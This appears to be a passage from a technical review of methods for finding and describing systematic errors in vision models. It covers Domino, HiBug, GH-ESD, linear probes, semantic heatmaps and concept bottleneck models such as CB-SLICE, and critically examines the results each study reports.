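The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026), which tested six open models on nearly 27,000 yes-or-no questions about 520 driving images. Many of the questions concern what a driver should do, so the scores don't measure tagging directly, but some of the weaknesses, such as trouble with negation, would affect tags too. On negated questions about road junctions from the nuScenes dataset, the best model, Qwen2.5-VL, was right only 56.8% of the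 time, when guessing would give 50%. It scored 73.4% on questions about bad weather, but the other five models scored between 36.6% and 52.2%.

These results suggest that tags such as "not occluded" are risky. A model that overlooks "not" could mark hidden pedestrians as visible and visible ones as hidden. It is safer to ask the model whether any part of the pedestrian is hidden and have a program convert "no" to "not occluded". CLIP has to choose between texts, so a developer can instead replace "not occluded" with a positive description such as "a person whose whole body is visible".

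Models can still favour one answer when questions are worded positively. On the weather questions, Gangisetty and colleagues found that SmolVLM was right on 86% of questions whose answer was "no" but only 44% of those whose answer was "yes". Moondream had the opposite bias. LLaVA-OneVision, which had the best overall score, was right on 74.5% of the "yes" questions and 81.5% of the "no" questions. If it tagged occlusion equally well and one pedestrian in five was occluded, only about half of its "occluded" tags would be right. Out of 100 pedestrians, it would correctly tag about 15 of the 20 occluded ones and wrongly tag about 15 of the 80 visible ones.

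All six models are small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the strongest current models would probably do better. Running one of those on every pedestrian in a large dataset may cost too much, but a developer can reserve it for the slices that a cheaper tagger has found. The worst slice on BDD100K contains only 319 pedestrians, so a person could also check them. Either check would remove false tags from the slice, but it would not recover photographs of foggy nights that the cheaper tagger marked as clear.

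## Must the features be listed in advance?

The fixed list of nine features that Gannamaneni and colleagues used for celebrity portraits did not cover at least one of the classifier's weaknesses. One of the classifier's two most prominent wrong answers was "pompadour", a hairstyle, but none of the features concerned hairstyles.

Researchers have tried three ways around the problem: grouping the errors first and looking for names afterwards, having a language model write the list, and testing whole sentences such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". For object detectors, testing sentences has given the best results so far, but on a benchmark that makes the task easier than it is in practice.

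### Grouping errors before naming them

Images with similar content tend to have similar embeddings, so a program can group them without any tags. Spotlight, published in 2022, searches the embeddings in the final layers of the model under test for dense regions where the model does badly. A person then has to name the groups.

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) automated the naming too, in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*. They trained a linear classifier to separate the images that the model got right from those it got wrong. Because the classifier's boundary is flat, a single direction in the embedding space leads from easier images to harder ones. Captions far along this direction describe the hard images, and an image generator can produce more such images.

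Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, use a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups. Each group has a typical CLIP embedding, a typical spread around it, and its own mix of correct labels and model predictions. The model scores how well an image fits a group:

fit = group's share of the data × density of the group at the image's embedding × (share of the group with the same label)^γ × (share of the group with the same prediction)^γ

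The algorithm alternates between assigning images to groups, in proportion to these scores, and re-estimating each group from its members. The exponent γ determines how much the errors matter. Suppose an image's embedding fits group A twice as well as group B, but the model's wrong prediction for it occurs in 80% of group B and 20% of group A. If the groups are otherwise equal, the image's score is twice as high for A when γ is 0, but twice as high for B when γ is 1. With a large γ, the algorithm groups images mainly by the type of error, even if they look very different.

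To name a group of images, Domino averages their embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. It then picks the phrase whose text embedding best matches the remainder. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a group of cars in snow might be "car".

The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 problems with known answers. In each, a subclass was rare in the training data, the class was correlated with an irrelevant feature, or a subclass had many wrong labels. Domino found the planted slice in 36% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the correct name or a synonym first for 35% to 41% of the slices, depending on the type of problem.

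When the classifier relied on an irrelevant feature, a much simpler method beat the mixture model. It only sorts images by their correct label and the classifier's prediction. If a classifier relies on long hair to predict a necklace, most of the people it wrongly labels as wearing one will have long hair, so this sorting groups them together.

### What the groups contained

Gannamaneni and colleagues ran all three methods on their portrait classifier and compared each method's top group with the five weakest slices according to the human annotations. They measured overlap using IoU, computed over images instead of pixels.

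| Method | Images in top group | Error rate | Share of all errors | Overlap with the five weakest slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 11,726 | 62% | 64% | 0.13–0.24 |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 33% | 0.31–0.32 |
| Jain and colleagues | 2,642 | 43% | 24% | 0.11–0.16 |

They argue that one human concept is unlikely to explain 64% of a model's errors, so Domino's group probably mixes several. The numbers support this. The group's overlap of 0.24 with the slice of people in hats who aren't bald implies about 4,200 shared images, so at least 3,000 of the group's roughly 7,200 errors must come from outside that slice. Some of these may be the pompadours, but Domino's captions were so generic that a developer would have to look at the images to find out.

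The overlap figures understate how well Spotlight did. The same hat slice contains 9,795 images, so even if all 4,050 images in Spotlight's group belonged to it, the overlap would be only 0.41. At the measured overlap of 0.31, about four-fifths of the group were people in hats, which a person looking through the images would probably notice. Jain and colleagues' method also produced a description that mentioned hats. But neither method clearly identified women in hats, the weakest slice.

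Gannamaneni and colleagues concede that grouping could reveal weaknesses outside their list, if someone can tell what the groups mean. Eyuboglu and colleagues cite medical imaging models that seemed to detect collapsed lungs but partly relied on chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. These models often failed on untreated patients. A list of patient characteristics such as age and sex would not have revealed this weakness.

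Others doubt the descriptions as well as the groups. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2024) reports that grouping first often leads to poor descriptions and incoherent groups. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that the descriptions come from a separate model and may not reflect how the model under test reached its output.

Grouping works well when one strong cue divides the images. The Waterbirds test uses images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and classifiers tend to rely on the background. Zhang and colleagues list Domino's precision at 10 on this test as 1.00, meaning that all ten of its top-ranked images belonged to the slice it was supposed to find. On NICO++, which combines six classes with six contexts, Domino scored only 0.24 to 0.27.

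### Letting a language model write the list

If every image has tags before the search begins, each slice comes with a description. *HiBug* (Chen, Li and Xu, 2023) kept this advantage but used ChatGPT to propose the features. For a classifier that detects lipstick, for example, ChatGPT suggested attributes that describe human appearance. BLIP, a vision-language model, then collected possible values for each attribute from a few representative photographs and assigned one to every image. The program then only had to calculate the accuracy for each combination of tags.

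Chen and colleagues tested HiBug on 457 of Domino's problems in which a classifier relied on an irrelevant feature. HiBug identified the exact feature in 73% of them and at least the right kind of feature in 85%, for instance "female" when the answer was "male". They estimated Domino's chance of giving correct feedback at about 20% by multiplying its average precision at 10 (50%) by how often it gave the right description (41%).

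That comparison favours HiBug, because the 457 problems are those out of the full 880 in which the classifier depended most strongly on the feature. Average precision at 10 is also not a probability of success, since a group in which five of the top ten images belong to the slice could still receive the right name.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the weak slices stayed weak on new images. In an ImageNet test with ten classes, they selected slices at least 20 percentage points less accurate than the model as a whole. On new images, these slices were only about 10 points below average. In a test with retail products, the gap remained about 24 points. Some small slices look bad partly by chance, so a developer should expect the worst ones to improve on new data even if nobody fixes the model.

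HiBug's lists were often inconsistent. Its values for age included "young", "teens" and "12", so similar people could end up in different slices. It also concentrated on the main object and neglected the background. Its successor, *HiBug2*, prompts a GPT model for features of the object, the background and the whole image. It also prompts the model to describe how pairs of images differ, and fixes the possible values before tagging the dataset.

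This can lead to features that few people would have thought of. One was whether a man-made object was visible. BLIP tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture included such an object, like a zoo's iron fence, even though the feature seemed irrelevant to classifying bears.

HiBug2 searches the combinations in much the same way as SliceLine, with a minimum slice size of ten images. It then removes slices on which the model does better than on the broader slices that contain them. For combinations of four features, this was about 510 times faster than checking every combination.

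The difficulty is the number of results. Using combinations of three features, HiBug2 found 4,808 error slices for the detector YOLOv8 in a set of 2,481 images. Even the best of the four detectors had 2,014. Many of these slices describe images that are hard for any detector. On average, the worst tenth of the slices for one detector overlapped by 86% with those for another. To find problems specific to one detector, a developer could begin with the slices on which the others do better.

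Some slices also share a fault. In one experiment, retraining a classifier on 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears raised its accuracy on that slice from 50% to 88%, and on slices that shared one of the two tags from 84% to 86%. Accuracy on unrelated slices fell from 83% to 79%, probably because the model overfit to the new pictures.

The slices can still help a developer choose training data. Three methods each selected 500 extra images for a detector with an initial mean average precision of 0.651. Random selection raised the score to 0.655, HiBug to 0.673 and HiBug2 to 0.683.

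Chen and colleagues warn that the language model may fail to propose relevant features when the task is unusual, so their interface lets users add features themselves.

### Testing whole sentences

Tags also describe relations poorly. A bicycle behind a person and a person behind a bicycle can both produce the tags "bicycle", "person" and "occluded". No simple set of tags describes a dumpster that looks like a truck, because the resemblance itself causes the error.

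The GH-ESD method by Zhang and colleagues works with complete sentences, which they call hypotheses. Some come from the prior knowledge of a language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, which receives a short description of the task and lists situations in which a detector might miss an object, report one that isn't there or confuse it with something else. For bicycles, the list might include "bicycle lying on the ground" and "bicycle at night".

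Other hypotheses come from the data:

1. A vision-language model writes captions for particular regions of sample images, concentrating on features that the language model has suggested.
2. A language model extracts recurring features and their values from the captions, such as "occlusion: by person, by car".
3. It merges values that mean the same thing and removes irrelevant ones.
4. It rewrites the remaining values as sentences that can be checked against an image.

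A smaller vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then compares each sentence with each object or error. It receives the image, the coordinates of a box and the sentence, and must answer "yes" or "no". Before choosing a word, the model computes a number for each possible answer, and GH-ESD turns these two numbers into a matching score:

score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

If the number is 2.0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", the score is 0.82. On a subset of the researchers' data, these yes-or-no scores had an average precision of 0.47, compared with 0.23 when the model wrote down a number between 0 and 1. Adding "not sure" as a third answer lowered the average precision to 0.18.

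Finally, GH-ESD tests whether errors become more common as the matching score rises. If a detector has trouble with bicycles behind people, it should fail more often on clear examples than on doubtful ones. GH-ESD discards objects that score 0.5 or less, sorts the rest by score and moves a window along the list. It fits a straight line to the errors in each window and accepts the hypothesis if any line's slope exceeds 0.2. A slope of 0.2 would mean that the error rate rises by 10 percentage points between scores of 0.5 and 1.

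This test avoids having to choose an error rate above which a slice counts as weak. It also helps reject sentences that the vision-language model matches to the wrong objects, since those matches should show no consistent trend. But it could miss a weakness whose error rate is equally high for every score above 0.5.

### Results on the GESD benchmark

To compare methods, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, GESD, from 12,116 photographs of everyday scenes, streets and faces. Annotators spent 1,500 hours on it. Experts described 42 kinds of failure for the benchmark, and 21 of them concern object detection. These 21 include missing a closed umbrella, mistaking paper for a book and reporting the reflection of a face as a real one.

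For each known failure, the researchers took the closest slice a method had found and counted how many of that slice's top-ranked cases showed the failure.

| Method | Precision at 5 | Precision at 10 | Precision at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| HiBug2 with Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| HiBug2 with GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| HiBug, adapted to objects | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
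| FACTS, adapted to detection | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

With the same language model, HiBug2 was almost as good as GH-ESD for the first five cases but fell behind further down the list. This gap matters more to a developer who wants to collect a whole set of similar cases for retraining than to one who only wants to see a few examples.

Like Domino, FACTS groups images by their embeddings. The researchers had to count a whole image as an error if any box in it was wrong, so FACTS's low score doesn't show how well grouping would work on individual objects.

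The GH-ESD scores for the 21 failures range from 0.2 to 1.0, so their average has a standard error of about 0.05. GH-ESD's lead over HiBug2 could therefore have been noticeably larger or smaller with a different set of 21 failures.

The lists differ much more clearly in length. GH-ESD returned 102 sentences, while HiBug2 returned 3,666 combinations of up to three tags. Gemini-2.5-Pro judged whether each one meant the same as a known failure. It accepted 74% of the sentences and 36% of the combinations. The accepted sentences covered 90% of the known failures, and the accepted combinations covered 71%. A developer reading both lists would have to discard about 27 sentences and 2,300 combinations as irrelevant.

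Gemini-2.5-Pro judged sentences that it had also generated, so it may have been more inclined to accept their style. A person would be a better judge and could read all 102 results in an afternoon.

A high precision doesn't guarantee the right name, either. In one known failure, the model missed people inside cars. The closest sentence from GH-ESD was "out of focus person", which had a precision of 0.9 because nine of its ten top-ranked cases were people inside cars. A developer who trusted the sentence would collect blurred photographs of people instead of photographs of people inside cars.

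### How the benchmark makes the task easier

GESD contains only errors that fit one of the experts' descriptions. Wherever a model made any other error, the researchers replaced its output with the ground truth. This gives every method a clear target, but it also removes errors that would make the search harder on real data.

The replacement may have affected one of the study's examples. GH-ESD rejected the hypothesis "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend. But none of the 21 detection failures concerns distance. If a detector missed a distant car that didn't fit any of the 21 descriptions, the benchmark recorded the car as detected. The rejection is therefore weak evidence about whether detectors have trouble with distant cars.

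Random errors would also make the trend test less reliable. The researchers give five objects as an example of the smallest window they would accept. Suppose a detector fails on 20% of the objects that match a sentence, and the sentence has nothing to do with the failures. If the scores are evenly spaced, a window of five has a 27% chance of producing a slope above 0.2 by luck. A list of 100 objects contains 20 separate windows of that size, and the chance that at least one passes is over 99%.

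Larger windows don't solve the problem at this threshold. If the scores of the 100 objects are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, a single window containing all of them still passes about 24% of the time. Such chance results are much rarer on GESD, because an unrelated sentence will usually match objects that have no errors.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter version of the test, which requires a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.5 between the ranking by score and the errors. Its F1 score on the benchmark was 0.78, against 0.77 for the steepest slope, and remained stable when they corrected for testing many hypotheses. Because the stricter version is about as accurate, it is the better choice for real data.

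### Did the sentence improve the detector?

The researchers then used one hypothesis, "bicycle partially occluded by a person", to retrain a detector. They used GH-ESD to find the images that matched this hypothesis among the 3,252 COCO training images that contain bicycles. Ordinary retraining on all the images raised the mean average precision for bicycles from 27.20 to 28.58 on a scale of 0 to 100, while retraining that used the hypothesis raised it to 33.59.

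The second figure also reflects a different training method. GroupDRO divides the training data into groups and gives more weight to those on which the model does badly, as measured by its loss. Here, the groups depended on each object's class and whether its image matched the sentence. The learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, was also five times as high as in ordinary retraining.

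The extra weight for difficult groups can't explain much of the gain. At each step, GroupDRO multiplied a group's weight by e^(0.00001 × loss). Ten passes through the images, in batches of 16, take about 2,000 steps. Even if one group's loss were 1 higher than another's at every step, its relative weight would grow by only about 2%.

The method also gives small groups as much weight as large ones from the start, which could have helped with partly hidden bicycles. But dividing the data by class alone might have had a similar effect, as might the higher learning rate. To separate these explanations, the researchers could repeat the training with the same settings but a sentence unrelated to the detector's errors. If the score still rose to about 33, the sentence about bicycles would not be the reason.

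HiBug2's test with 500 extra images is smaller in scope but easier to interpret, because it included a random selection of the same size for comparison. For now, it is better evidence that describing errors helps repair a detector.

### Fixed lists and open lists

Gannamaneni and colleagues prefer a fixed list because safety engineers can take it directly from the operational design domain. The results then refer to conditions the engineers have already agreed to test, and developers know what data to collect. Zhang and colleagues reply that many failures don't break down into separate tags, and that nobody can list all of them beforehand.

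Most of GH-ESD's performance came from failures that a language model could guess from a description of the task, which suggests that an open list of features is less open than it appears. With only the sentences from prior knowledge, GH-ESD had a precision at 10 of 0.62, about the same as HiBug2. With only the sentences from the data, it scored 0.21, and with both it scored 0.73. Adding the sentences from the data therefore gave GH-ESD its lead over HiBug2.

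A fixed list lets engineers choose in advance which features the search will test, an advantage that better language models won't remove. If "fog" is on the list and the test set has enough accurately tagged foggy images, finding no weakness in fog is evidence that the detector copes with it. An engineer who has to show that a car is safe in fog needs that evidence, and a search can't provide it if nobody listed fog and no language model wrote a sentence about it, because fog was never tested.

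An open list is more useful to a developer who already has a folder of unexplained errors. If a sentence such as "dumpster that looks like a truck" describes a real weakness, the developer can add it to the fixed list and test every later version of the detector for it. Checking one sentence is fast enough to repeat, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B took about 10 seconds per 1,000 images on a single GPU.

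## Can the features be read from inside the model?

Konforti and colleagues object that tags and captions come from a second model, so they may match the failures of the model being debugged without contributing to them. For one group of misclassified portraits of women, a caption-based method gave the keyword "native" and Domino gave "man", and neither word would help a developer fix the classifier.

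Researchers can instead look for semantic features in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. A feature represented there is called a concept. Researchers can often find concepts, but finding one doesn't prove that the model's output depends on it. That dependence is easiest to test in models designed to base their predictions on named concepts, but these models tend to make more errors on difficult groups of images.

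### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from a layer's activations. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. For example, if activation *a* tends to be high and activation *b* low when a pedestrian is present, the probe might predict a pedestrian whenever *a* − *b* exceeds 0.5. If a probe works well on new images, the concept is linearly encoded in that layer. A more complicated calculation might still recover a concept that a linear probe misses.

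*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* applied probes to six models small enough to run in a car. The researchers used CARLA to render sets of images that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which of a truck's blinkers was on. For each concept, they placed the object at up to six distances, from 5 to 50 metres. They usually trained each probe on 400 images of each kind and tested it on 50 of each from a different map. They also asked the models a question about each test image, such as "Which of the truck's blinkers is on?"

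The table compares the models' answers with probes on the last layer, for objects 5 metres away.

| What the model has to report | InternVL3.5: answer / probe | Qwen3-VL: answer / probe | Ovis2.5: answer / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a pedestrian is present | 87% / 95% | 94% / 96% | 99% / 100% |
| Number of traffic barrels, from 0 to 4 | 74% / 96% | 88% / 98% | 87% / 98% |
| Which blinker is on | 50% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
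| Which way a pedestrian is walking | 53% / 63% | 45% / 61% | 50% / 65% |
| Which way a bicycle is moving | 50% / 79% | 40% / 75% | 49% / 84% |

The study distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a perceptual failure, the last layer does not linearly encode the information, so the probe and the model's answer are both poor. The pedestrian's walking direction is the clearest example. In a cognitive failure, the probe succeeds but the model answers wrongly, as InternVL3.5 did with the blinkers. The bicycle's direction falls between the two. A better vision encoder might fix a perceptual failure, but InternVL3.5 already encodes the information about the blinkers and would need different training to use it.

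A probe can succeed where the model fails, even though both use the same activations. After the last layer, the model applies only one more linear step, which scores every possible next word. The weights in that step are fixed and have to serve every question, whereas the probe's weights are fitted to one. InternVL3.5 scored exactly 50%, which a model would also get by always answering "left". The researchers found another possible cause in the vocabulary of about 150,000 words and word fragments, where a fragment such as "tw" can take probability away from the correct answer "Two".

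A probe can also fail because of how the researchers summarised the activations. They first averaged the activations over the whole image, which removes most information about location, and a probe on InternVL3.5's vision encoder then identified the active blinker only 54% of the time. When they averaged the left and right parts of the image separately, probes on Ovis2.5's vision encoder reached about 92%. At 20 metres or more, however, the vision encoders seemed to retain too little detail to identify the blinker.

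### What a successful probe does not prove

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may rely on something that often appears with the concept rather than on the concept itself. The researchers tested this by applying probes trained on simulated images to real photographs from nuScenes. The probes for the presence of a pedestrian were right on 82% to 98% of 168 photographs, depending on the model. The probes for the number of pedestrians were right on 62% to 90%, but this test used only 52 photographs. The study has no such test for blinkers or direction of movement.

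Even a probe that has learned the right concept doesn't show that the model uses that concept. To test this, the researchers added a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations while the model was describing an image, a technique called activation steering. If the model uses the direction the probe found, the description should change accordingly. For every model, steering away from "pedestrian" removed the person from at least 94% of descriptions, while the rest of the description stayed accurate. Steering from one barrel to two worked in only 43% of InternVL3.5's descriptions. For DriveFusionQA, a model trained for driving, steering from one pedestrian to two worked in 3 of 38 descriptions, although the probe for that concept was 82% accurate.

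These rates are somewhat generous because the researchers tried several steering strengths on each image and counted a success if any worked. A high rate shows that a concept can influence the output when amplified, but its normal influence may be much weaker.

In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) measured that normal influence for false alarms on construction sites. Zhou gave two vision-language models 355 pairs of images, with the same worker near an excavator in one image and far from it in the other, and asked whether each scene was hazardous. Both models encoded the distance. A probe's score ranked a near scene above a far one with a probability of 0.82 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.91 for InternVL3.5. The models still classified 74% and 100% of the far scenes as hazardous, respectively.

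Zhou explains this by splitting the model's hazard score into two parts:

score = *b* + Δ × *r*

Here *r* is 1 if the worker is near and 0 if far, Δ is the effect of moving the worker closer, and *b* is the average score of a far scene. The model raises an alarm if the score is above zero. If *b* is 3 and Δ is 1, a far scene scores 3 and a near scene scores 4, so the model ranks the two correctly but raises an alarm for both. In the experiment, the presence of a worker influenced the score 2.4 times as much as distance did in Qwen2.5-VL and 3.2 times as much in InternVL3.5.

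In this case, steering did not remove the bias. Making the decision depend explicitly on the distance the model had encoded did help. This raised the share of far scenes that Qwen2.5-VL correctly classified as safe from 36% to 58%, without causing it to miss more real hazards. Someone who looked only at the false alarms might have collected more pictures of distant workers to improve the model's vision, even though vision was not the main problem.

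### Locating a fault with semantic heatmaps

Probes need labelled examples of every concept. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) avoided this requirement by translating a model's embeddings into CLIP's. They studied ResNet18, an image classifier, on photographs in ten classes such as truck, ship and dog. The classifier's encoder turns a photograph into an embedding of 512 numbers, and its head, a single linear layer, turns the embedding into a class.

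The translation maps the classifier's embedding of an image, *z*, to *Mz* + *d*. The researchers chose the matrix *M* and the vector *d* to bring the translated embedding as close as possible, on average, to CLIP's own embedding of the same image. They could then compare the translated embedding with the text embedding of any concept. For a photograph of a truck, it should be more similar to "metallic" than to "ears", which the researchers write as "metallic > ears".

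With 18 concepts, there are 18 × 18 = 324 such comparisons. A semantic heatmap is a grid that shows the share of images in a group for which each comparison holds. For example, if "metallic > ears" holds for 450 of the 474 correctly classified trucks, the cell for that comparison contains 0.95. The researchers computed these grids in advance from a set of test images. The absolute difference between the grids for correctly classified and misclassified trucks shows which concepts differ most between the two groups.

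The same translation can help locate the fault. The method considers only misclassified images that CLIP itself classifies correctly, and gives CLIP the translated embedding:

- If CLIP now picks the wrong class, the embedding is probably bad, so the method reports an encoder error.
- If CLIP still picks the right class, the embedding probably contained the necessary information, so the method reports a head error.

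The method separates encoder errors from head errors, which is close to the distinction between perceptual and cognitive failures. ResNet18 misclassified 163 of 5,000 test images, of which CLIP classified 145 correctly. The method attributed 61 of these to the encoder and 84 to the head. For one misclassified ship, CLIP classified the translated embedding as a frog, which indicates an encoder error. For another, CLIP classified the translated embedding as a ship, although ResNet18's head had labelled it a dog, which indicates a head error.

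Hu and colleagues tested the method by deliberately damaging the model. When they randomised some weights throughout the encoder, the method attributed 91% of the resulting errors to the encoder, and when they damaged the head, it attributed 98% to the head. But when they damaged only one block of layers inside the encoder, it attributed 72% of the errors to the head, which was intact. A possible reason is that the damage shifted the embeddings enough to cause errors in the original head but not in CLIP. A "head error" can therefore mean that the encoder and the head are mismatched, and retraining only the head might leave the underlying fault in the encoder.

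There is less evidence for the concept-based explanations. For trucks with encoder errors, the largest differences mostly involved "wheels" and "text", and Hu and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble with images containing them. But this group has only eight images, so each one changes a percentage by 12.5 points, and the reported differences of 25 to 45 points come from about two to four images.

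The researchers also used the heatmaps to detect errors while the model was running, by checking whether a new image's grid looked more like the grid for correct or for incorrect outputs. Depending on the class, this caught 50% to 100% of the misclassifications. These figures are uncertain because only about 41 errors, or four per class, were left for testing. For horses, the method also flagged 92% of the correctly classified images as errors.

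The table's total is much lower, at 16% of errors caught and 5% of correct images flagged. At those rates, the method would catch about 7 of the 41 errors and raise about 59 false alarms. An ordinary total couldn't be lower than every class's result, so the researchers probably calculated this one differently, perhaps with one pair of heatmaps for all classes.

The heatmaps still depend on CLIP for their vocabulary, and they show only which concepts differ between successes and failures. To find out whether "wheels" matters, a developer would have to change that concept and see whether the output changes.

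### Models that predict through concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) makes this test simple. Its concept encoder turns an image into probabilities for named concepts such as "medium size" or "black bill". Its label predictor then chooses the class from those concepts alone. A developer can overwrite any concept and observe the effect on the class. Researchers call this an intervention. Training usually requires images labeled for every concept and for the class.

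CB-SLICE, the method by Konforti and colleagues, uses interventions to find and describe error slices. It begins by selecting the concepts that most influence the model's predictions on misclassified images. Each concept receives this score:

score = (1 − *p*) × D(prediction if absent, current prediction) + *p* × D(prediction if present, current prediction)

Here *p* is the concept encoder's probability that the concept is present. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities, *u*, differs from another, *v*. It is the sum of *u* × ln(*u* / *v*) over all classes, and it is zero if the two sets are identical.

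Suppose the encoder gives "medium size" a probability of 0.8 for a small land bird. In the experiments, the label predictor receives only yes or no for each concept, so it receives "yes" and predicts a waterbird with 80% probability and a landbird with 20%. Setting the concept to "yes" changes nothing, so that part of the score is zero. Setting it to "no" changes the prediction to 30% waterbird and 70% landbird, which gives

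D = 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.2) ≈ 0.58

score = 0.2 × 0.58 + 0.8 × 0 ≈ 0.12

Because the formula multiplies influence by uncertainty, it can give a low score to an influential concept that the encoder predicts wrongly with high confidence. If the encoder had assigned 99% probability to "medium size", the score would have been only 0.01 × 0.58 ≈ 0.006, even though correcting the concept would change the prediction just as much.

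CB-SLICE averages the scores over the misclassified images of each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class. It then groups the misclassified images by their logits for these concepts. A logit is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which turns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.99 into 0, 1.4 and 4.6, so it distinguishes fairly confident predictions from very confident ones. Like Domino, CB-SLICE groups the images with a mixture model, but it adds terms that favour groups whose members have the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts.

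Finally, CB-SLICE chooses keywords for each group. It intervenes on each concept again, this time measuring how much the change affects an image's probability of belonging to the group. The top concepts become the keywords, each marked with whether the model predicted it to be present and whether that prediction was correct.

One group contained landbirds that the model had classified as waterbirds. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the water background alone is unlikely to explain these errors, though a caption might imply that it does. The keywords suggest that the errors came from wrongly predicting "medium size". About 94% of the birds labelled as medium-sized were waterbirds, including all of those with a lake behind them. The keywords show what the images in the group have in common, which may not be what causes the errors. A developer could test the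 explanation by correcting the size and checking whether the class changes.

### How well CB-SLICE finds known errors

Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four collections with known error slices: Waterbirds, portraits from CelebA, photographs of cats and dogs in unusual places (MetaShift), and pairs of handwritten digits that the model had to add (MNIST-Sum). The table gives the results for CBMs with both parts trained together. Purity is the share of a discovered group that belongs to the known slice it matches.

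| Collection | Precision at 10: CB-SLICE | Best other method | Purity: CB-SLICE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| CelebA | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| MetaShift | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| MNIST-Sum | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

CB-SLICE leads throughout, probably in part because it groups only misclassified images, while methods such as Domino also include correctly classified ones. Konforti and colleagues consider this difference the likely reason for the lead.

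The reported accuracies allow an estimate of how much this matters. In the Waterbirds validation set, the CBM misclassified about 30 landbirds on water and 8 on land, so 79% of the misclassified landbirds were on water. For waterbirds, the known slice makes up 28% of the errors. Sorting the errors by true class alone would therefore give an average purity of about 0.53, which is twice the best result for the other methods but well below CB-SLICE's 0.76. For MetaShift, it would give about 0.72, equal to the best other method.

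CB-SLICE also depends on good concept labels, and it requires a CBM. Most perception models are not CBMs, so a developer would usually have to train one for the analysis, and it may make different mistakes from the original model. On 50 pictures of dogs indoors, an ordinary network made 12 errors and the CBM made 29. The ordinary network did not make at least 17 of the CBM's errors, so explaining those would not help debug it. The CBMs were also less accurate on most of the other known slices. All four tests use classifiers that give one label per image, so they don't show how well the method would work for a detector.

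### Errors that do not come from the concepts

A model that predicts only from concepts can make systematic errors even when its concept predictions are correct, although Konforti and colleagues reason that such errors must come from wrong concept predictions. In their own MNIST-Sum results, for example, the model correctly recognised both digits in pairs of twos but gave their sum as 5. The training set contained only 25 of these pairs, compared with 250 of most others, and the label predictor had not learned the combination.

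CB-SLICE can reveal these cases because all the keywords for the group are then correct predictions. A developer then knows to collect more examples of a rare combination instead of improving how well the model recognizes any one concept. Men with blond hair and without a big nose are another example. About 1.5% of the men had this combination, compared with 22% of the women.

Concept leakage is harder to notice. A concept leaks if its predicted value contains information about the class that the true value does not. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", because the team helps it predict "male". A developer who changed the value of "young" would then also change the hidden information about the team, and could wrongly conclude that age had caused an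 error.

*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage for each concept as

leakage = max(0, I(predicted concept, class) / H(class) − I(true concept, class) / H(class))

H is the uncertainty about the class, and I is the amount by which knowing the concept reduces it. Suppose classes A and B are equally common and unrelated to age. A model gives "young" a probability of 0.9 for young people in class A and 0.8 for those in class B. For older people, it gives 0.2 in class A and 0.1 in class B. With a threshold of 0.5, every prediction about age is correct. But the exact probability always reveals the class, so the leakage is 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible.

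Konforti and colleagues reduce leakage by rounding each concept to yes or no, which would remove it completely in this example. Rounding doesn't always remove all leakage, though, because mistakes can also carry information. If a model wrongly predicts a long beak for every waterbird, its "long beak" concept indicates that the bird is a waterbird, not that its beak is long.

One test for leakage is to shuffle the concept labels among the images, so that they contain no information about the class, and then retrain the model. If the new model still classifies well, it must be getting the information some other way. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used tests of this kind and found strong leakage in a common type of CBM that learns without human concept labels. The leakage occurs because the model's label predictor uses the exact values of the concepts.

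Low leakage does not guarantee a faithful explanation either. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard CBM had a leakage of 0.052, while ECBM had 0.002. ECBM's leakage was low because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts, so its concepts don't explain its errors even if they are accurate.

### Extracting concepts from a trained model

A perception model that already exists was probably not built around named concepts. Its individual units rarely correspond to one concept each, which is also why Kim and colleagues could use their activation patterns only to refine labels. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the mixture. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations in terms of a larger set of units and then reconstructs the original activations from them. Training minimises

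reconstruction error + λ × sum of the new units' activations

The second term keeps most of the new units at zero for any given image. Each unit then tends to respond to one recurring pattern, which may be easier to name.

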